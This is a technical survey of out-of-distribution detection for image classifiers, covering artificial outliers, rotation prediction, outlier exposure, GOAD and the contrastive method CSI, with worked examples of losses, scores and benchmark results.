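# Artificial outliers as contrastive negatives for out-of-distribution detection: rotated images, generated outliers and where the method fails

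## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and why detectors train on invented ones

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. An image classifier with ten categories assigns one of them to any picture it receives. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich note in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) that deep networks tend to do so with high confidence even when the picture belongs to none of the categories. To guard against such errors, a detector gives each input an anomaly score, and a person or a more cautious program handles any input that scores above a threshold.

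Normal examples are usually much easier to collect than anomalies. Recording how a machine behaves when it fails may mean destroying it, as Tax and Duin observed in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (2001), and records of past failures don't cover new kinds. One family of methods therefore creates artificial outliers by rotating normal images, pasting patches into them or sampling new images from a generator, then trains a network to separate these outliers from the normal data. Creating them requires guessing what real anomalies will look like, and much of the research since 2018 concerns that guess.

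### The task and its settings

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point that falls where normal data are improbable. If $p^+$ is the probability density of the normal, or in-distribution, data, the anomalies are the set $\{x : p^+(x) \le t\}$ for some small threshold $t$. Some writers distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties. Among cats, a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier, and a new breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three.

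Novelty detection, anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection have different set-ups, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Novelty detection assumes clean training data that share one concept. Anomaly detection allows for a few unnoticed anomalies in the training set. OOD detection usually starts from several classes and must also sort normal inputs into those classes.

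Experiments on artificial outliers use three settings. In the one-class setting, a single class, such as dogs, is normal and every other class is an anomaly. In the unlabeled multi-class setting, the normal data mix several classes, but the detector has no labels showing which class each image belongs to. The labeled multi-class setting adds those labels, so the detector can also work as a classifier and use its own uncertainty as a sign of an anomaly. A method for unlabeled data can run on labeled data by ignoring the labels, but it then typically does worse than methods that use them, as Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues note in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022).

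Anomalies can also be either semantic or low-level. A semantic anomaly is a new sort of object, such as a dog among cats. A low-level anomaly is a flaw in a familiar object, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet. To show why semantic anomalies are hard to detect, Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is more similar, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. A detector that compares raw pixels will get this wrong, so detectors need features closer to whiskers and slit pupils. In industrial inspection, a defective screw is still plainly a screw, and the defect may occupy a tiny part of the picture.

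Three datasets recur in the literature. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. ImageNet-30 has 30 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs. On both, researchers usually run a one-vs-rest test, in which they train on one class, test on all of them, repeat this for every class and average the results. MVTec AD is for detecting manufacturing defects. Its training images show flawless screws, bottles, wires or carpet, and its test images include both flawless and damaged ones.

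### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and a perfect detector has 100%.

A detector with dogs as its normal class might give three dog images anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a fox 0.4, a cat 0.7 and a truck 0.9. The cat and the truck outscore all three dogs, and the fox outscores two, so the detector orders eight of the nine pairs of one anomaly and one dog correctly, and its AUROC is 88.9%. The one error involves the fox, which is a near-distribution outlier, meaning an OOD input that differs only subtly from the normal data.

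AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a working detector has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm. Lower is better. In the example, catching 95% of three anomalies means catching all three, so the threshold must be 0.4, the fox's score. The dog, at 0.6, then raises a false alarm, and FPR95 is 33%. Many papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and report the share of anomalies that also pass. That share is also one in three here, but the two conventions generally give different numbers.

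AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, using its lack of confidence as the anomaly score. Its AUROC of 89.3% sounds respectable, but its FPR95 was 34.9%, meaning it had to flag more than a third of the normal images to catch 95% of the outliers.

### Learning by comparison

Because comparing raw pixels is misleading, modern detectors compare images in a space learned by a neural network. This network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

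A simple anomaly score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity between a test image's embedding and those of the normal training images. If the normal images are dogs, a new dog whose nearest training image has similarity 0.95 scores −0.95, and a truck whose nearest training image has similarity 0.4 scores −0.4, which is higher and so more anomalous. This nearest-neighbor scoring needs no anomalies, but it needs an encoder that puts dogs close together and everything else somewhere different. Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues stress this dependence on the encoder in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025).

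Contrastive learning is one way to train such an encoder. Many detectors build on SimCLR, the method of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR makes two copies, or views, of each image in a batch and randomly augments them, for instance by cropping or shifting the colors. The encoder embeds each view, and a small network called the projection head maps the embedding to another vector, which the training loss uses. After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

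The loss takes each view in turn as the anchor. The other view of the same image is its positive, which training pulls closer, and all remaining views in the batch are negatives, which training pushes away. Write $z_i$ for the anchor's projected vector, scaled to length 1 so that a dot product equals a cosine similarity, and $z_{i^+}$ for the positive. The loss for that anchor is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{i^+}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

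The sum runs over every other view in the batch, including the positive. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. This loss is called NT-Xent, short for normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy.

A batch of two dog photographs, A and B, yields four views: the anchor and its positive from A, and two negatives from B. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.8 to the positive and 0.3 and −0.1 to the negatives, with $\tau = 0.5$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 1.6, 0.6 and −0.2, and the exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 0.82, which add up to 7.59. The positive's share of the total is 4.95/7.59, or 65%, and the loss is $-\log 0.65 = 0.43$. If training lowers the nearer negative's similarity from 0.3 to 0, its exponential drops to 1, the positive's share rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

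The loss pushes harder on negatives that are more similar to the anchor. Its slope with respect to a negative's similarity is that negative's share of the denominator, divided by $\tau$. The shares here are 24% and 11%, so the nearer negative gets a bit more than twice the push. At a temperature of 0.1, it would get about 55 times the push. This stronger push is one reason to want artificial outliers close to the normal data. However, both negatives in the example are dogs, and pushing apart samples of the same class, known as class collision, is especially undesirable in a one-class detector.

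SupCon, the supervised contrastive loss, uses labels to avoid this. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), an anchor's positives include its own second view and also every view of other images with the same label. If $P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$, the loss averages over them:

$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

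When $P(i)$ contains only the second view, the formula is NT-Xent again.

SupCon has the opposite problem when it is trained on dogs alone. Both photographs now carry the label "dog", so all three other views are positives and no negatives remain. The loss in the example becomes 1.36. Its minimum, $\log 3 = 1.10$, occurs when the three similarities are equal, and an encoder can reach it by mapping every image to a single point, which would include images of trucks. Salehi and colleagues describe the same trivial solution in Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to place normal images near a fixed center. They report that after enough training the network maps every input to one point, normal or not. Adding a second label, and images that carry it, prevents this solution in SupCon.

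### Detection as classification against artificial outliers

The idea of creating the second class artificially predates deep learning. Theiler and Cai, in *Resampling Approach for Anomaly Detection in Multispectral Images*, shuffled the attributes of their data to create a "background class" and trained a classifier to distinguish the real samples from the shuffled ones. This was a rule of thumb for some years, until Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out when it is justified.

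Let $Q$ be the unknown distribution of normal data and $\mu$ a reference distribution that the user picks and can sample from. Let $h(x)$ be the density of $Q$ relative to $\mu$: roughly, how many times more often $Q$ produces points near $x$ than $\mu$ does. A point counts as anomalous when $h(x) \le \rho$, for a threshold $\rho$ that the user also picks. Now build a mixed dataset. With probability $s$, draw a point from $Q$ and label it normal; otherwise draw from $\mu$ and label it artificial. By Bayes' rule,

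$$P(\text{normal} \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}.$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > (1-s)/s$, and the right-hand side equals $\rho$ when $s = 1/(1+\rho)$. With that $s$, the best possible classifier between real and artificial samples is also the best possible anomaly detector for the chosen $\mu$ and $\rho$. Steinwart and colleagues proved that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest achievable error exactly when the regions it accepts as normal converge to the true normal region. Classification error on held-out data can therefore rank detectors without any real anomalies.

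Steinwart and colleagues tested their method on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, with 12 numbers describing each hour. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, to separate this traffic from 10,000 artificial points spread uniformly over the data's 12-dimensional range. It did much better at nearly every threshold than a one-class version trained without artificial points. But the test measured how tightly each method enclosed the normal traffic relative to uniform samples, not how many intrusions it caught, and they conceded that this may have penalized the one-class version. They also warned that their justification covers only samples from the chosen $\mu$, and that other ways of inventing outliers may lead to bad results.

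*Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) describes the reference measure $\mu$ as a prior on the distribution of anomalies. A uniform $\mu$ is meant to reflect no knowledge of where anomalies fall. That choice is workable in 12 dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each).

Tax and Duin had already described what goes wrong. Suppose the normal data fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the artificial outliers fill a cube with sides of length 1.1. In $d$ dimensions, the outer cube has $1.1^d$ times the volume of the inner one. That ratio is 2.6 for 10 dimensions, 6.7 for 20, about 14,000 for 100, and roughly $10^{127}$ for 3,072. Tax and Duin print "more than 3000" for 20 dimensions, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect their argument. Even with outliers confined to a sphere fitted around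 the data, they used 100,000 of them for handwritten digits compressed to about 30 dimensions.

A uniformly random image is colored static. No feasible number of such samples would include anything resembling a fox, and a classifier can separate dogs from static without learning anything about dogs. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

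Davenport and colleagues drew their artificial points near the data to try to keep them useful. They picked a training point at random and sampled from a sphere around it, with a radius equal to the average distance to the tenth-nearest neighbor. This already abandons the uniform prior, and image methods have gone much further. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) describes today's self-supervised detectors as a shift toward non-uniform priors, each with its own bias about what anomalies look like. Lunardi and colleagues list four sources of artificial anomalies: geometric transformations such as rotation, local damage such as cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere, generative models, and real images from an unrelated dataset.

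When $\mu$ is such a guess, the 2005 result is weaker than it seems. A classifier that separates upright dogs from rotated dogs learns where upright dogs outnumber rotated ones. A truck is neither, so the training data do not determine which side of the boundary it falls on. Whether the detector catches trucks depends on how the network generalizes, which has to be tested by experiment.

Among generative models, recent work relies mostly on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in small steps. Training mixes each real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over perhaps a thousand steps, so $x_t$ ranges from a slightly grainy photograph to almost pure noise. A network receives $x_t$ and the step number and learns to estimate the noise.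 To generate an image, the model starts from random noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise and repeats until a clean image remains. Text-to-image models also give the network an encoded caption, which steers the result. Generation can also start from a real photograph with only some noise added. Adding less noise keeps the output closer to the original, so the amount of noise controls how far the outliers lie from normal data.

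### Real images as outliers

The alternative to inventing outliers is to borrow them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed training with real images from an unrelated dataset and named the technique outlier exposure. For a classifier that assigns probability $p_y(x)$ to class $y$, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\, p(x'))\big].$$

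The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the normal data $D_{\text{in}}$. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's output on the borrowed outliers $D_{\text{out}}$, which is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. Training for ten more passes raised the classifier's AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% and cut its FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. The test anomalies came from other datasets, which the network had never seen.

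Artificial outliers did much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network, then the leading type of image generator, to supply the outliers. AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and FPR95 got worse. Adding outlier exposure to the same classifier raised AUROC to 97.2%. The generators of 2018 could not reliably produce even moderately larger images, so the comparison reflects the limits of those generators more than those of generated outliers in general.

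Very few real images suffice as outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary two-class classifier on ImageNet-30, with one class as normal and random photographs as outliers. With 64 outliers, it beat the specialized detectors they compared it with. Performance dropped quickly when they blurred the outliers, even slightly. They concluded that natural images are informative because they contain detail at many scales, so each one serves as many examples of "not this class".

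Liznerski and colleagues repeated the test against a stronger method, a contrastive detector that uses rotated copies as negatives. The classifier needed about 256 photographs to outperform it, and with the full outlier set the classifier reached 97.7% while the detector reached 91.6%. They also searched for the single most useful outlier per class and got 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, but nobody could run that search in practice because it used the test anomalies. With the worst single outliers, the ordinary classifier fell to 26.3%, far below chance.

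Part of this success comes from the design of the tests. Yoo and colleagues object that researchers take the outliers for each benchmark from the same collection that supplied the benchmark, using tiny web images for CIFAR-10 and the wider ImageNet for ImageNet-30. Even after researchers remove overlapping classes, the training outliers and the test anomalies are both everyday photographs from the same source.

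Outlier exposure loses that advantage on MVTec AD. In experiments by Liznerski and colleagues, using ImageNet photographs as outliers gave an AUROC of only about 70% on this dataset, compared with about 99% for the best method of the time. Adding more photographs made almost no difference, because pictures of cats and trucks contain nothing that resembles a scratch on a screw.

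## Predicting how an image was rotated (2018–2019)

Unlike outlier exposure, rotation prediction needs only the normal images. Each image appears in four orientations, turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a network learns to recognize the turn. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, devised the task to learn image features without human labels, not to find anomalies. If $R_r(x)$ is image $x$ turned by $r$ degrees and $p(r \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the network gives to rotation $r$, the loss for one image is

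$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p(r \mid R_r(x)).$$

Resizing an image leaves faint traces that a network can learn to detect instead of using the image's content. Quarter turns don't leave these traces because they only rearrange pixels. The features learned from predicting rotations also worked well for classification. On CIFAR-10, Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two blocks of a network to predict rotations and only the last block on class labels. This network classified 91.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained entirely on labels.

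### From rotation prediction to anomaly detection

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, used a network's mistakes in predicting an image's orientation to find anomalies. A network trained only on images of dogs should recognize the orientation of a new dog and do worse on a truck.

With four rotations, the method works as follows. The 5,000 dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set become 20,000 images in four classes, one for each rotation, and an ordinary classifier learns to tell the classes apart. At test time, the detector turns the new image in all four ways and runs the classifier on each copy. The softmax, the classifier's last step, gives four probabilities that add up to 1. They might look like this, with the probability of the correct rotation in bold:

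| Rotation of the copy | Output for a dog (0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) | Output for a truck (0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | **0.94**, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | **0.55**, 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 |
| 90° | 0.03, **0.90**, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.25, **0.20**, 0.15, 0.40 |
| 180° | 0.05, 0.01, **0.92**, 0.02 | 0.45, 0.10, **0.35**, 0.10 |
| 270° | 0.02, 0.07, 0.03, **0.88** | 0.15, 0.45, 0.10, **0.30** |

The average probability of the correct rotation is 0.91 for the dog and 0.35 for the truck. The negative of this average is an anomaly score. The rotation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}$, which is 0.09 for the dog and 1.12 for the truck, can also serve as the score.

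The method treats all four rotations as equal classes, and the network should predict the rotation of a normal image well in every one, so the rotated copies don't serve as outliers. They aren't contrastive negatives either, because the loss never compares two images and has no term that pushes a rotated dog's embedding away from an upright dog's. Rotated copies became negatives only in 2020, with the contrastive method CSI.

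Golan and El-Yaniv actually used 72 transformations: every combination of four rotations, an optional mirror flip, and a shift of a quarter of the image in either direction, or none, along each axis. Blurring, sharpening and changes of brightness curve made detection worse, so they dropped them. They also replaced the average with a score that takes the wrong answers into account. For each transformation $T_i$, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which describes lists of probabilities that add up to 1, to the classifier's outputs on the training images. If $\mathbf{y}(T_i(x))$ is the list of outputs for one transformed copy and $\tilde\alpha_i$ holds the fitted parameters, the normality score is

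$$n(x) = \sum_i (\tilde\alpha_i - 1)\cdot \log \mathbf{y}(T_i(x)).$$

If the normal objects look much the same upside down, the classifier will regularly split its probability between 0° and 180°. An image with that split looks anomalous under the simple average but normal under the Dirichlet score, which accounts for the same split in the training images.

On one-class CIFAR-10, the method reached a mean AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD, the best earlier detector in the comparison. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, with one species as normal and the other as the anomaly, it averaged 88.8%, while no earlier method averaged above 52.5%. Its CIFAR-10 results varied by class, with 95.7% for automobiles and 95.5% for horses but only 72.4% for cats. For airplanes it scored 74.7%, no better than a one-class support vector machine on compressed images.

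Golan and El-Yaniv describe the simple average as only slightly worse than the Dirichlet score. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a larger difference when they ran the published code without the Dirichlet step. The mean fell from 86.0% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.5% to 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

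### Why the task favors shape

Gidaris and colleagues argue that to recognize that a photograph of a dog is upside down, a network has to find the dog, tell its head from its legs and have learned how dogs usually stand. Maps of the network's activity showed it concentrating on eyes, noses, tails and heads. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a zebra, whose stripes may be enough to classify it but not to tell whether it is upside down.

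Golan and El-Yaniv tested whether such features are specific to the normal class. They trained a network on handwritten 3s, then adjusted the pixels of an image of a 0 step by step to raise its normality score. After 200 steps the 0 had begun to look like a 3. Images that were already 3s hardly changed under the same procedure.

Later measurements support a weaker version of the shape argument. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tests networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counts how many of the answers matching either one match the shape. For AlexNet, an older image network, the share was 47.0% when trained on rotation and 29.8% when trained on labels. For the newer ResNet-50, the shares were 32.3% and 21.9%. Most of the ResNet-50's difference came from texture answers, which made up 29.8%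 of all answers with rotation training and 48.2% with labels, while shape answers barely differed, at 14.2% and 13.5%. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) also reports a strong texture bias in most networks trained without labels. Rotation prediction makes a network rely less on texture but doesn't force it to use shape, because any cue with a usual orientation will do, including a horizon.

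The task also teaches the network nothing when the transformation leaves the normal class unchanged. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network to distinguish handwritten 8s from their mirror images, which look almost the same, and used 3s as anomalies. The AUROC was 64.6%, compared with 95.7% when 3s were normal and 8s were anomalies. Replacing the flip with a shift of seven pixels, which does change an 8, raised the AUROC on the first test to 91.9%.

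### Rotation as a second task for a classifier

In the labeled multi-class setting, a network can learn the classes and the rotations together. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second output layer, or head, for the four rotations and trained it on

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x) + 4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}(x).$$

Their detector combines both heads. Written so that a higher value is more anomalous, the score is

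$$s(x) = -\text{KL}[\,\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\,] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}(x).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$. The classifier is usually confident on normal images, which makes the divergence large, whereas the rotation loss on these images is small. The published formula has a plus sign before the KL term, which would make the two terms offset each other.

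The baseline was maximum softmax probability, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as a measure of normality. Averaged over eight kinds of OOD input, AUROC rose from 91.4% to 96.2% and FPR95 fell from 28.7% to 16.0%. Excluding the three kinds that were random noise or computer-drawn blobs, the AUROC gain was 5.9 points rather than 4.8. The hardest set was CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes. On that set, AUROC rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, but FPR95 fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%.

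In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) object to tests that treat one dataset as normal and another as OOD, because a detector can succeed by picking up differences in how people collected and processed the images. One of Golan and El-Yaniv's results shows this risk. With CIFAR-10 as normal and shrunken ImageNet pictures as OOD, their two-headed classifier reached an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for a leading method. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) later found that faulty resizing had left artifacts in those ImageNet pictures. A score that measured only the smoothness of an image, with no neural network, reached 90.5% on them. With correctly resized pictures, a rotation detector trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.5% to 83.2%.

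Ahmed and Courville criticized the one-class test because in practice a one-class detector usually has to find subtle variations of the same object rather than tell trucks from dogs. They preferred to leave one class out of a classifier's training data and test whether the detector flags images of that class. They report that predicting rotation as a second task helped in this test too.

For the one-class setting, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the class labels and added shifts of eight pixels. Four rotations, three vertical positions and three horizontal positions give 36 versions of each image, and three heads predict the rotation and the two shifts. The detector sums the probabilities of the correct answers over all 36 versions, and a low total marks an anomaly. This method scored 90.1% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 83.3% for rotation alone. A classifier trained with outlier exposure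 scored 87.3%, and combining the two methods gave 95.6%.

### Distances instead of probabilities

Bergman and Hoshen identified a flaw in using softmax outputs as anomaly scores. The four probabilities add up to 1 for any input, even a rotated truck that belongs to none of the four classes of rotated dogs. Nothing in the training data determines how the network will divide the probability among those classes, so some anomalies will get high probabilities for the correct rotations by chance.

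Their method, GOAD, replaces the classes with regions of the embedding space. An encoder $f$ maps each transformed image to a point, and each transformation $m$ has a center $c_m$, the average of its training points. For each training image and transformation, the loss is

$$\max\Big(\|f(T(x,m)) - c_m\|^2 + s - \min_{m' \neq m}\|f(T(x,m)) - c_{m'}\|^2,\; 0\Big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the point is closer to its own center than to any other by a margin of at least $s$ in squared distance. Of these methods, this one is the closest to contrastive learning, since it pulls points toward the center of their own transformation and pushes them away from the other centers. However, it doesn't compare images with one another.

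To score a test image, GOAD transforms it in every way and turns the distances back into probabilities. If one transformed copy lies at squared distance $d_k$ from the center of transformation $k$, the probability that $k$ produced it is

$$q_k = \frac{\epsilon + e^{-d_k}}{M\epsilon + \sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of transformations. The anomaly score sums $-\log q_k$ for the correct transformation of each copy over all $M$ copies. The small constant $\epsilon$ matters for points far from every center. For example, suppose there are two transformations and an anomaly's squared distances to the centers are 20 and 22. Without $\epsilon$, the nearer center gets a probability of 88%, even though the point is close to neither. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, both get about 50%. A normal point at squared distances of 0.5 and 4 gets 97% for the nearer center either way.

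GOAD scored 88.2% on one-class CIFAR-10 with the same transformations as Golan and El-Yaniv and no Dirichlet step. But the networks in these papers differed, and the ranking changed when Tack and colleagues reran three of the methods on a common one, ResNet-18:

| Method | Published AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 | Rerun on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Golan and El-Yaniv, 72 transformations | 86.0% | not rerun |
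| Rotation only | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Rotation plus translation | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| GOAD | 88.2% | 85.1% |

Changing the network raised rotation prediction's score by five points and lowered GOAD's by three. Both changes are larger than the 2.2 points by which GOAD had improved on Golan and El-Yaniv, so it is doubtful that distances work better than probabilities, at least for images.

GOAD's more lasting contribution was to extend the approach to tables of numbers, which have no orientation. Bergman and Hoshen multiplied each row by each of up to 256 random matrices and trained the network to recognize which matrix produced each result. Using fewer than 16 matrices gave poor results. The distances seem unnecessary here too. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) reports similar results with an ordinary classifier on three of four datasets and a lower score on the fourth (95.0 against 98.9).

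Both kinds of detector assume clean training data, but a few unnoticed anomalies do limited harm. Salehi and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis that explains this by comparing the combined gradients of the normal and anomalous images during training. The squared size of each group's combined gradient grows roughly with the square of the number of images in the group. If 5% of the training images are anomalies, normal images outnumber them 19 to 1, so the ratio of the squared sizes is about 19 squared, or 361 to 1.

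### Where rotation prediction broke down

On one-class ImageNet-30, rotation alone reached only 65.3%. Some of the 30 classes, such as manhole covers, soccer balls and acorns, have no clear upright position, and Gidaris and colleagues had already named round objects as an exception to their argument. But symmetry can't explain the whole shortfall, because Hendrycks and colleagues raised the score to 81.6% just by adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image but can't reveal the orientation of an object that looks the same every way up. Adding shifts and a test for resizing brought the score to 85.7%.

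They also reported that this beat a classifier trained with outlier exposure, which scored 56.1%. That baseline was probably badly trained, since Liznerski and colleagues later got 97.7% from such a classifier on the same benchmark.

Rotation prediction worked less well when the normal data was more varied. When Golan and El-Yaniv used broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes as normal, the mean AUROC was 78.7%, but invertebrates other than insects scored 58.0%, below the 65.0% of a support vector machine working on raw pixels. Tack and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet-30 without labels. With Places-365, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data, rotation prediction scored 52.6%, rotation plus translation 53.1% and GOAD 51.0%, all close to chance. Rotation prediction alone did better on other OOD sets, scoring 89.9% on textures, 77.2% on dogs and 70.0% on a mixed set of pets.

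A likely reason is that the detector catches only images whose orientation the network fails to recognize. ImageNet-30 includes barns, mosques, schooners and volcanoes, so a network trained on it learns what upright buildings and landscapes look like and can orient unfamiliar scenes too. The same problem arises with outliers that resemble the normal data, since a scratched screw is as easy to orient as a flawless one. Class labels can compensate, because the classifier's uncertainty adds a second signal. In the labeled CIFAR-10 test, Hendrycks and colleagues reached 92.2% against Places-365, although maximum softmax probability alone reached 87.7%.

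## Rotated copies become negatives (2020)

Unlike rotation prediction, CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") compares images with one another. Tack and colleagues built it by adding rotated copies of the normal images to SimCLR's batches as negatives. SimCLR's developers had found that some augmentations, including rotation, can make the learned features worse for classification. Adding rotation to SimCLR's augmentations trains the encoder to give an upright dog and an upside-down dog the same embedding, whereas CSI trains it to give them different embeddings.

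Two other groups reported in 2020 that a contrastive loss helps supervised classifiers detect OOD inputs. CSI mainly addresses the case without labels.

### The two losses

CSI produces positives with aligned augmentations, the same ones SimCLR uses: a random crop, a mirror flip, a change of colors and an occasional conversion to gray. It produces negatives with shifting transformations, which by default are rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

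Training makes one copy of each image per shifting transformation, then two randomly augmented views of each copy. With $n$ images and $K$ shifting transformations, the batch contains $2Kn$ views. The first loss applies SimCLR's NT-Xent formula, unchanged, to all of them. An anchor's positive is the other view of the same image in the same orientation.

A batch of two dog photographs, A and B, now yields 16 views, because each photograph appears in four orientations with two views of each orientation. If the anchor is an upright view of A, its one positive is the other upright view of A. The remaining 14 views are negatives, compared with two in plain SimCLR. Six of them show A turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and eight show B, two in each orientation.

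Suppose that early in training the encoder mostly ignores orientation. The anchor might have a similarity of 0.8 to its positive, 0.7 to each rotated view of A and 0.2 to each view of B. With a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95 for the positive, 4.06 for each rotated view of A and 1.49 for each view of B. The total is 41.2, the positive's share is 12% and the loss is 2.12. The six rotated views make up 59% of the total, so they receive most of the push away from the anchor, and each gets 2.7 times as much as a view of B. To lower their similarity to the anchor, the encoder has to represent which way up the dog is. If training lowers that similarity from 0.7 to 0, the positive's share rises to 22% and the loss falls to 1.53.

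The experiments used batches of 128 photographs, which makes 1,024 views per batch. Each anchor then had 1,022 negatives, only six of them from its own photograph. With the similarities above, those six would make up less than 2% of the total. This dilutes the signal about orientation much more than in the two-image example, which may be one reason why a second loss helps.

The second loss, rotation prediction, trains a linear layer on top of the encoder to recognize which shifting transformation produced each view. CSI averages each loss over all views and minimizes their sum, with equal weights. Tack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch this way for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

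The rotated copies are meant to stand in for OOD inputs, but neither loss marks the upright images as normal. A dog turned by 90 degrees also serves as an anchor, with upright dogs among its negatives. The contrastive loss doesn't pull different upright dogs together either, because each upright dog's negatives include upright views of other dogs as well as its own rotated views. Only the classification loss encourages upright dogs to share features, since the linear layer has to put them all in one class. SimCLR's class collision therefore remains, and later work such as *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (2023) makes the normal data more compact without using shifted copies as negatives.

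### The score

Unlike SimCLR, CSI keeps the projection head after training and uses its output to score images. Let $u(x)$ be that output before scaling to length 1, and let $x_m$ be the training images. The basic score is

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \cos\big(u(x), u(x_m)\big) \cdot \|u(x)\|.$$

The first factor is the test image's cosine similarity to the nearest training image, and the second is the norm (length) of the test image's vector. A high value of their product indicates a normal image, so the anomaly score is the negative of that product.

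The norm is a surprising choice because the training loss scales every vector to length 1 before comparing it with others. Yet when Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-10 had longer vectors than images from CIFAR-100, and the norm separated the two datasets better as training went on. They suspect this happens because lengthening the vectors is an easy way to make two views of an image more similar. If the ends of two vectors are one unit apart, their cosine similarity is 0.5 when both have length 1 and 0.94 when both have length 3. Training encourages longer vectors only for the kind of image it uses.

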